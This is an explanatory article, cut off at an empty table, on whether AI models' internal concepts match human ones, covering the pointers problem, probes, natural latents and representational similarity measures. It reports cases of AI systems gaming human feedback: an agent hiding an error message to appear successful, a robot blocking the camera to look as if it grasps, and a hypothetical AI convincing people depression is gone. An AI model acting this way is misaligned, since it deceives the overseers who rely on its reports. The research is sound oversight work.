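# Measuring whether a model's internal concepts are ones humans can evaluate

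## Why judging a model's values requires shared concepts

People who oversee an AI system often need to judge its values, meaning which outcomes it favours and which it avoids. They can do this only if the system's internal distinctions, such as between harm and help, correspond to distinctions people understand. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) calls this correspondence concept alignment and argues that it has to come before any attempt to align values. In one of the paper's examples, a young child and an adult are dividing juice. The child watches equal amounts go into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, but believes the tall glass contains more juice because the child does not yet have the concept of volume. Both may want a fair split, but they will still disagree about whether they have one.

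The mismatch can enter an AI system through the feedback people give. The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes such a case in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). An AI system shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world equal to a similar one without a genocide. Other worlds come with news pictures of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The rankings therefore fit the hypothesis that the person dislikes reports of mass killing better than the hypothesis that the person dislikes mass killing itself.

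OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's choices between pairs of video clips. Instead, it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the evaluators. The developers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which worked only because someone already knew what information the evaluators were missing.

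*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a general result about this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people compare outcomes after seeing only part of what happened, training teaches the system to maximise apparent value, which is the value people expect from what they saw, rather than true value. In the paper's example, a software agent fails to install a graphics driver and sends the error message where the user will not see it. A user who takes the lack of an error message as a sign of success prefers that run, so training rewards hiding the error. The theorem applies when events fully determine what the person sees. In those settings, if the behaviour with the highest apparent value does not also have the highest true value, it must inflate people's estimates of its results, sacrifice true value to make a good impression, or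 both.

### The pointers problem

Showing people more would help with a hidden error message. Wentworth's argument is that more data cannot solve the problem in general.

People care about the actual state of the world, including things they will never observe, such as whether a stranger on another continent is happy. The stranger's happiness is a latent variable, a quantity that someone infers from evidence rather than observing directly. Most of what people value is like this. People infer trees, cars, other people and their moods from the light that reaches their eyes, and a happy smile and a fixed grin can look the same. A person's values therefore take as inputs the latent variables in that person's own model of the world. An AI system might predict the world very well using quite different quantities, and its model would then contain nothing that the person's values could take as inputs.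 The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another system's model of it corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means.

Sometimes nothing in an AI system's model corresponds to a human concept. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, gives a more ordinary case in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). People speak of depression as if it were a single hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI system models all of those links in detail but has no variable for depression. If people ask it to eliminate depression, it could try to convince them that depression is gone. It could also use the cruder human model, but then it would act on worse predictions. Having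 people rank the system's proposed actions instead of the outcomes does not solve this, because people cannot foresee all the effects and lack the concepts to understand some actions. A premodern thinker, for example, would have had trouble ranking proposals for genetic engineering.

Wentworth's remedy is to translate between the two models by finding the right correspondence, which he thinks exists for at least some concepts. "Tree" picks out a repeating pattern that even an alien would find useful for prediction. When such translation is possible is a separate theoretical question. Demski doubts that translation is quite the right goal. People often trust an eminent psychiatrist's view of how depressed a patient is over their own, even if they don't share the psychiatrist's theory. They need reason to believe that the expert's estimate tracks the truth. If the goal were agreement with their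 own estimate, a system could reach it by fooling them. *Constituting What Counts*, which draws on Husserl and Heidegger, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the aim should be a meeting point between the human's picture and the model's, so that the model's reasoning stays answerable to what people care about.

On either view, people need evidence about the model's concepts. A psychiatrist has a licence, a track record and a human mind, but a neural network has at most a track record, so researchers also examine its internals.

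### Representations, concepts and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. For each input, every unit produces a number called its activation. The activations across a layer form the model's representation of the input, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how several fields use the word "representation" and found that machine-learning researchers fairly commonly apply it to any internal state that carries information about something. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A concept is a distinction that a person or a model draws between things, such as "broken promise" or "has a red wing". Researchers have no agreed standard for when a system has a concept. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*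 (2022) bases its criteria on five conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Two matter a great deal for judging values: concepts act as causes within the mind, and they are public, so two people can have literally the same one.

The basic tool for finding a concept in a model's activations is a probe. To build one for "broken promise", researchers would collect sentences that describe broken promises and similar sentences that do not, record the model's activations for each, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the activations to a threshold. If it works on new sentences, the information is present in a form that simple processing could read. The information may still be present in another form if the probe fails. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain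 information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear probe could read that information.

### Why correct answers do not settle the matter

Language models discuss suffering and promises much as people do, but they may not have the same concepts, so we still need to check. When a person talks this way, we can usually infer that they have the concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a short exam can catch nearly all of these misunderstandings. A model that misunderstands the concept in some other way could pass the same exam.

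Two networks can behave identically and still be organised differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by conventional training. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input, and no test of outputs could tell the two apart. Each internal unit can also be drawn as a picture, which let the researchers see how the networks build up the image. The evolved network came close to having one component for each regularity in the skull, while the conventionally trained one split such regularities into disconnected pieces and mixed them with unrelated ones. These are toy networks, and the experiment does not test the hypothesis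 that large language models are similarly disorganised.

Evidence from larger models comes from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids changing, then applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle tests a simple concept such as "inside and outside". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of that year by asking them to state their rule as well as give an answer. In one puzzle the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer with a different rule: find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. OpenAI's o3 slightly outscored people overall, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, against about 7% for people.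 The comparison is not quite even, because people saw images while the models read grids of numbers, and the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. The gap is still large, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, which is a reason to examine activations directly. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type for *ConceptARC at Scale*, and a human annotator recognised the intended concept in 96.75% of them. The models' representations, however, clustered mainly by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving an object, and much less by concepts like "inside and outside", so it would be wrong to assume that the models sort these puzzles as people do. This isn't evidence of an alien concept, since people understand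 recolouring too. The models may also still represent "inside and outside", because clustering picks up only the most prominent differences and a probe might find fainter ones.

### Four requirements

For a person to rest a value judgment on a model's concept, four things need to hold. Different tests bear on each.

- The model draws the distinction. Probes test this, by checking whether a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations.
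- The model relates the distinction to other distinctions as people do, so that cruelty sits nearer to neglect than to bad weather. Similarity scores test this, by comparing which items the model treats as alike with which items people, or their brains, treat as alike.
- The model uses the distinction when it acts. Steering tests this: researchers add a direction to the activations and check whether behaviour changes as the concept would predict.
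- A person can recognise the distinction and correct it. Experiments with human users test this, as do models that let a person overwrite a mistaken concept and see what happens to the final answer.

A model can meet some of these and fail others. Baker and colleagues class both linear probes and similarity analysis as tests of whether information is usable, which leaves open whether the system uses it. A part of the brain may carry information about which way a field of dots is moving without affecting what the animal decides. Neuroscientists credit the area called MT with representing motion partly because interfering with it changes a monkey's decisions. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) likewise points out that a unit that researchers have matched to a concept need not play that concept's role in the model's prediction. A language model might also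 place "man" and "king" in the same relative positions as "woman" and "queen". Rane and colleagues regard this as a clue to human-like structure, but say it does not show that the model uses the concepts as humans do.

Unlike the other tests, correction requires a standard for error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines an activation pattern as representing a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Suppose an internal state responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged by correlation alone, it accurately represents "face or outlet". It becomes a mistaken face detector only once someone decides that it should detect faces. Similarly, a state that responds to both suffering and sad music is in error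 only relative to a human idea of what it should detect.

Researchers can also measure whether a person has recognised a model's concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes showing people new examples, asking them to predict how the model will classify each one, and scoring the predictions against the model's actual classifications. Someone might learn this way that a model's concept of a "good response" includes flowery language. The proposal extends to concepts that no human yet has, such as a pattern in chess that only a superhuman program exploits. If researchers cannot query the concept directly, they can check whether the person gets better at the task, for instance whether a chess player's rating rises.

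### Having a concept and sharing an attitude

A model could satisfy all four requirements for cruelty and still not avoid cruelty. An effective torturer needs a good grasp of what hurts.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a formal model that keeps the two apart. They assume that a person values a course of events x by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes it:

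G(x) = f₁(x)·r₁ + f₂(x)·r₂ + …

Each f is the strength of a feature, such as how much suffering x contains, and each r is the weight the person gives that feature. The f's belong to the person's concepts and the r's to their values. Two agents with identical f's can have opposite r's, so evidence that an AI system shares people's features does not reveal its weights. But without shared features, people who discovered one of its weights would not know what it applied to. Real moral judgment may not work by adding up weighted features, but the distinction between concepts and values does not depend on that simplification. This model of judgment also separates three reasons why people cannot score everything an AI system does. They may not see all of x. They may see it but be unable to judge a feature, as when x is a mathematical proof and the feature is whether the proof is correct. Or they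 may judge every feature well but be unable to turn their own weights into an explicit number.

Language models show signs of a similar split. *HARC* (2026) found one direction in the activations of two small open models that tracks whether a request is harmful, and another that tracks whether the model refuses. The two directions agree more closely in some layers than in others, and in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. The paper hypothesises that some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is still there. If the signal is still there, the model would recognise the harm and help anyway.

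*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering 14 models, by adding directions for moral concepts to their activations, shifted their answers on a standard moral questionnaire. This is good evidence that the models use these concepts when they answer moral questions, but it provides little evidence of how much the concepts influence a model doing something else, such as completing a task for a user who would prefer a shortcut.

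Psychologists have looked for the same split in people with psychopathic traits, with mixed results. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses one explanation, that such people can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* supports this explanation but notes that earlier experiments contradict one another. However, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separated judgments about causing emotional distress from judgments about causing physical harm, and found that psychopathy does affect some moral judgments. It suggests that earlier studies found no effect because standard moral dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can reason about without responding to a victim's distress. Language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about morality,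 so they could be expected to do well on such tests.

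## Theory: when one system's concepts can be translated into another's

A language model could do well on any such test and still draw different distinctions from the people who wrote it. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated the underlying problem with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit", "stage in the life of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and whatever the speaker does will fit all three. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues apply the same argument to a chatbot's use of English.

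*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from Quine's related point that two entire models of the world can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) gives a simple case in which one forecaster treats a series of numbers as rolls of a single biased die, while another fits a large neural network to the same numbers. Both forecasters would accept the same bets, but nothing in the network has to resemble the die's bias.

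People can usually translate each other's concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so, as Wentworth and Lorell point out, they must have ruled out nearly all its possible meanings before they hear it. But babies have human brains and grow up among the things their parents talk about. An AI system may not divide the world into the same concepts, and an observer who overlooks such a mismatch can badly misjudge someone's values.

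### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study this error in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. An observer watches someone's path ζ, which is a sequence of situations and actions, and asks which rewards R would explain it. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

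P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer works out how someone with rewards R would act, given the rules T for where each action leads. People often plan with a simplified picture of their situation, which the paper calls a construal and writes as T̃, but standard methods assume that they plan with the true rules T.

In the paper's example, a woman wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

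The remedy is to infer the rewards and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

We can't tell from a single trip to the restaurant whether a woman likes fast food or doesn't know about the shortcut, but a second trip might help. If she goes to the bakery when she can reach it by the street, not knowing about the shortcut would explain both trips, while a taste for fast food would explain only the first.

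The researchers simulated this with three small mazes, in which some blocks had notches that a walker could pass through. A walker who ignored the notches could reach the preferred goal in only one maze and settled for the other goal in the remaining two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the goal visited more often, while the joint method inferred the correct preference. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% also got this case right, compared with 98% or 99% in three easier cases. People's inferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, but these correlations are based on only four cases. The instructions also warned participants that walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can use this kind of explanation when someone suggests it, but not how often they would think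 of it themselves.

The paper also gives an upper limit on how much the observer's performance can change if it ignores construals:

gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max‖T − T̃‖₁

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The last term is the largest difference, for any action, between the outcome probabilities under the true rules and those under the person's construal. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A small mismatch can therefore cause a large error when distant consequences matter, although the typical error may be much smaller than the limit.

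In these simulations, the joint method only had to choose between two construals the researchers had written in advance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. The coffee drinker is also a mild case of conceptual mismatch. She knows what an unlocked building is and is only mistaken about this one, so an observer could describe her error using its own concepts. If a person used a concept the observer lacked, the correct construal would not be among the observer's hypotheses, and the observer could not infer it however much behaviour it saw. It therefore matters whether one system's model is certain to contain another's concepts.

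### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth has proposed that one system's concepts can often be translated into another's. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts summarise the information about a part of the world that is relevant far away from that part, and a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts. The hypothesis is about actual minds, so no proof could establish it. Wentworth and Lorell prove a narrower theorem about when translation is guaranteed to be possible.

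Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. An approximate version requires only that the remaining uncertainty, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), is at most a small number ε. H is entropy, measured in bits, and the uncertainty about a fair coin flip is one bit.

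Suppose 200 thermometers sit in a tank of well-mixed water, each with an independent error of about one degree. Let X₁ be the readings of the first 100 and X₂ the readings of the rest. The water's temperature satisfies mediation because once you know it, only the independent errors are left to predict. It also nearly satisfies redundancy because the average of either half is typically within about a tenth of a degree of the true temperature. Suppose Bob predicts the readings with a neural network in which nobody has labelled anything "temperature". If some quantities in the network account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, Alice can be confident that those quantities determine the temperature, at least approximately.

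The general theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

In the exact case, the proof is short. If Alice's latent is natural, then fixing Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent in his model, by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal in Alice's model, so they must also be equal in Bob's model, which makes the same predictions. Two quantities that are independent and always equal cannot vary, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, X₁ alone must then determine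 it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when the two conditions have small errors. If the mediation error is ε₁ and the redundancy error is ε₂, Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

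The direction of translation matters for oversight. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, the theorem lets people recover their own natural concept from the system's latents, but those latents may also contain a great deal that people have no concept for. Each latent determines the other only when both are natural.

Even translation from the system to the person is a weak form of sharing a concept. Since Bob may use the raw data as his latent, a hard disk full of thermometer readings would qualify. The theorem shows that the information is present, but the function that extracts it could be too complicated for any probe, and the system might never use the human distinction when it acts. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect more from real systems. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity to pass on information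 would tend to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that cannot rely on any single input would tend to keep track of it. These reasons make the natural abstraction hypothesis more plausible, but they are not part of the proof.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so an AI system could know far more than people about everything else. But people and AI systems never make exactly the same predictions, and near agreement is not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) demonstrates this with a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions are only about 50 bits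 apart by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty.

Alice and Bob disagree about the channel in any ordinary sense, and the post suggests that the measure of distance may be at fault. Some readers replied that a small amount of evidence should sometimes reorganise a person's concepts, as when a single experiment decides between two theories of the brain. The post also describes a way of constructing latents that limits the damage, though the limit weakens as the number of observed variables grows. In practice, a low average prediction error would not show that a model shares people's latents. Agreement is also likely to fail where an AI system understands something much better than people do, which is where people would most need a translation.

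Noise can rule out an exact natural latent even when the predictions agree exactly. In *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), Alice sees a fair coin flip and Bob sees a copy, which a fresh flip replaces 1% of the time. The two observations still share 0.955 bits of information, compared with one bit for a perfect copy. But every combination of results is possible, so there is nothing informative that both agents can work out with certainty, and no exact natural latent exists.

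A follow-up post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how close a latent can come. It measures the redundancy error as a remainder, which is how much each agent would still learn about the latent from the other's data. For any latent and any pair of observations,

Alice's remainder + Bob's remainder = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + m

where I is the information that one thing carries about another and m is the mediation error. A latent therefore leaves a remainder if it carries more information than the observations share, or if it leaves some of their agreement unexplained. In the thermometer example the exact temperature has no mediation error, but someone who has seen 100 readings would always learn about half a bit more from the other 100, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate. The same is true with a million readings each. Rounding the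 temperature to the nearest degree makes it easier for the two agents to agree on, but increases the mediation error, because within that degree both halves still tend to run high or low together. For quantities that follow a bell curve, the best compromise leaves up to about a fifth of a bit of each error.

How much error is tolerable depends on the concept. Half a bit hardly matters for temperature, where it reduces the typical error from 0.10 to 0.07 degrees. But someone with half a bit of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is 89% sure of the answer, which might not be enough if the question is whether a plan would harm someone.

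Moral concepts raise a harder problem than noise, because many of them depend on how different events fit together. Every part of the tank has the same temperature, but a broken promise can't be identified from only what someone said on Monday (X₁) or only what they did on Friday (X₂). "Broken promise" therefore fails redundancy altogether. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* asked more generally how a theory built on redundancy can handle information that the parts hold only in combination. Choosing different observations might help, since two witnesses who each know the whole story would both report the broken promise. But the natural latent would then be whatever makes their reports agree, which could be a shared rumour. Wentworth raised the same problem about mass killing and news of mass killing.

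Suffering seems to fit better, since a person's face, voice and later behaviour all give evidence of it. But people can hide pain, so the variable these signs reveal may be closer to "appears to suffer". Some concepts may not have a single human version to translate. Rane and colleagues note that people who share a language often mean different things by "love" or "democracy", and the same is surely true of "fair".

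According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, most everyday concepts, even cars and trees, are probably structures built from several natural latents. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation can partly describe such structures because it allows a separate latent for each group of observations, as *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains. In one example, 36 points on a plane form four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has a latent for the centre of each cluster, another for the centre of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. The theory scores a model by adding up the entropy of all the latents that contribute to a set of observations and comparing the total with the smallest possible value. Models that predict equally well can get very different scores, which gives a reason to prefer some over others despite Quine's argument.

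If two models both score perfectly, each latent in one is a function of its counterpart in the other and the more general latents above that counterpart. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case. Condensation therefore covers how concepts relate to one another, which a theorem about a single latent cannot. But a perfect score still requires each observation to reveal every latent that contributes to it, so broken promises remain a problem.

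*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that, by comparing sufficiently diverse classes of examples, a learner can identify the hidden concepts that generated the data without assuming what form they take. These concepts need not be the ones people use to judge the data.

### What an experimenter could measure

In principle, researchers could test for a natural latent inside a trained network. They would choose a human concept that is natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and then look for directions in the network's activations that satisfy the same conditions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* sets out what each result would mean:

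- If the activations along some directions satisfy only mediation, they encode the human concept and possibly other things too.
- If they satisfy only redundancy, the human concept contains all the information in them and possibly more. With the biased die, they might encode only how often it lands on 1 or 2.
- If they satisfy both, they and the human concept encode each other, at least approximately.

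An ordinary probe needs examples that people have labelled with the concept. This test would find the directions without labels, but researchers would still have to establish that the human concept is natural. They could show X₁ to one group of people and X₂ to another, and check whether the two groups reach the same judgments. They would also have to check that the network and the people make the same predictions. Finally, they would have to estimate how much information two complicated inputs share once the activations are known, which is difficult with many dimensions.

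No experiment yet seems to carry out this whole test on a trained network and a human concept. The closest work measures only what two sets of observations have in common. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, trained a network to separate the information that two observations share from the information unique to each, using only samples of the data. They tested it on pairs of artificial images whose shared features they had chosen, so they knew the right answers. Nobody has such answers for moral concepts like cruelty or fairness, so a comparable test of those would have to rely on people's judgments.

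## How representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment work

Researchers who compare a model with people usually check whether the two treat the same inputs as similar, which is simpler than checking whether one system's latents determine the other's. They call the degree of agreement representational alignment. There are more than thirty ways to score it. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, describes the two in his title as perhaps the most popular. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) from machine learning. A high score on either means two systems organise a set of inputs in much the same way overall, but they may still not share the one concept a value judgment depends on.

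### Comparing relations instead of units

You can't compare two networks by matching their units in order, because the order is arbitrary. If you train the same network twice from different random starting points, a unit that responds to fur in the first network may have its counterpart anywhere in the second, or several units may represent fur jointly. The two networks may also have different numbers of units. Matching a model to a brain is harder still, because a functional MRI scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and there is no reason for a voxel to correspond to any one unit in the model.

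Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing relations between inputs instead. In both a brain and a model, a dog and a wolf might produce similar patterns, and a teapot a very different one. Researchers can compare these relations without matching any voxel to any unit, which *Representational geometry* calls the "representational dissimilarity trick". They can also include people without scanning them, by using people's judgments of how different two things are or the time people take to tell them apart, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*.

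The distances between a model's representations give information that a probe's accuracy does not. One probe might separate dogs from wolves perfectly, and another might do the same for dogs and teapots. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2019) point out in *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* that two perfect scores do not mean the two differences are equally large. Finding out whether a model places cruelty nearer to neglect than to bad weather requires the distances.

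In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) accept that comparing relations leaves open whether two representations capture the same information about the world. They trace questions about shared representations back to John Locke, who considered whether we could tell if two people experienced colours differently. If every colour looked different to the two people but the relations among the colours were the same, their similarity judgments would match perfectly.

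### Representational similarity analysis step by step

Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Present the same inputs to both systems and record each system's response to each input, such as the activations in one layer or the activity in one brain region.
2. For each system, calculate how far apart the responses to every pair of inputs are. The resulting table is the system's dissimilarity matrix. With 92 pictures, it covers 4,186 different pairs.
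3. Compare the two matrices, usually by correlating their entries.
4. Estimate how uncertain the result is, for example by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the inputs and the people.

Researchers have to choose a measure of distance. Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally used one minus the correlation between the two patterns. Squared Euclidean distance is now a standard choice. For two inputs with activations xᵢ and xⱼ, it is

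d(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

which means taking the difference in each unit's activation, squaring it, and adding up the results. Noise makes any two brain recordings look further apart than they are, so van den Bosch and colleagues also recommend versions that correct for this.

Researchers must also choose how to compare the matrices. Pearson correlation measures how closely the distances in the two matrices follow a linear relationship, while Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the distances. Nili and colleagues prefer rank correlations because a scanner may distort the true distances in unmodelled ways. If a model predicts that many distances are equal, they recommend Kendall's τ_A, another rank correlation, because Spearman's can favour an oversimplified model over the true one.

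### Centered kernel alignment

CKA starts from similarities instead of distances. First subtract each unit's average activation across the inputs, which is the centering in the name. Then, for each pair of inputs, multiply the two activations of each unit and add up the products. The total is large and positive when the same units are above their averages for both inputs, and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. The table of these totals is called a Gram matrix. If K is one system's centred Gram matrix and L is the other's, linear CKA is

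CKA(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each written out as a list of numbers. It equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 if no unit in one system is linearly correlated with any unit in the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. To test it, they trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting points. They expected each layer in one copy to be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several versions of an older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA). But all the methods did reasonably well on transformers, the type of network behind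 today's language models.

Williams shows that RSA and CKA are nearly the same method. If you centre two matrices of squared Euclidean distances, so that every row and column averages zero, and then take the cosine between them, you get exactly the linear CKA score. Without this centring, the cosine between two distance matrices for three points in a plane cannot fall below about one third, so even systems that are as different as possible appear somewhat similar.

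### Which differences count

Linear CKA does not change if you renumber the units, rotate or reflect the whole cloud of points, or multiply every activation by the same positive number. The same is true of RSA when it uses squared Euclidean distances and compares them by correlation. Renumbering, rotation and reflection preserve every distance, and uniform scaling multiplies every squared distance by the same amount, which does not change the correlation.

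Both scores change if you stretch the cloud in one direction. If a network doubles its activations along one direction and the next layer halves its weights for that direction, the output stays the same, but the original and stretched representations no longer score as identical. Some researchers therefore argued for measures, such as CCA, that stay the same under every reversible linear transformation, including stretching.

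Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against this. First, they prove that such a measure usually cannot distinguish any two networks if each has at least as many units as there are inputs. This condition is easy to meet, since a layer may have thousands of units and an experiment only a few hundred inputs. Second, they argue that how much activations vary along a direction is meaningful. Activations tend to vary most along similar directions in networks trained from different starting points, and networks tend to learn along high-variance directions first.

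These are good reasons to take account of variance when comparing how networks learn, but they don't show that a direction with high variance matters more to a moral judgment. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that which representations should count as equivalent depends on the context. For example, ignoring rotation makes little sense if someone has built a representation in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", because rotation would destroy that axis's meaning.

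Reflection causes a similar problem when comparing values. Flipping a person's representation along the direction that separates good actions from bad ones puts each good action on the side where the bad ones were, but leaves every distance unchanged. Both methods therefore give the original and flipped representations a perfect similarity score, so a perfect score cannot show which side a system favours.

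### Nearest neighbours

CKA and RSA use every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality, but they found only a very weak trend when they measured this with CKA. They reasoned that the precise similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not be critical, so they chose a measure that uses only close neighbours.

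For each input i, find the k inputs nearest to it in system A and the k nearest in system B. Call these sets N_A(i) and N_B(i). Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average proportion that the two sets share. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives the formula for m inputs as

s = (1/mk) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with about 1,000 inputs. If four of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one system are also among its ten nearest in the other, that input contributes 0.4 to the average, regardless of the neighbours' order. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the measure ignores exact distances and the overall arrangement of the points. It could detect that two systems both place cruelty next to neglect, but not whether they agree on how far those concepts are from bad weather.

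The result depends on k. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score must approach 1 as k approaches the size of the set, since every input is then a neighbour of every other. Huh and colleagues also tried a hybrid of CKA and nearest neighbours, and found that the trend towards alignment became clearer as they reduced k. This could mean that models agree mainly about close relationships. The evidence for convergence therefore depends on which relationships are counted, and Huh and colleagues chose these after CKA had shown little convergence.

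### An example with four actions

Suppose a person and a model each read four short stories, in which someone keeps a promise, breaks a promise, returns a lost wallet or steals a wallet. The stories differ in moral valence (+1 for a good action, −1 for a bad one), topic (+1 for promises, −1 for wallets) and setting (+1 for indoors, −1 for outdoors). The setting makes no moral difference here.

| Story | Valence | Topic | Setting |
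|---|---|---|---|
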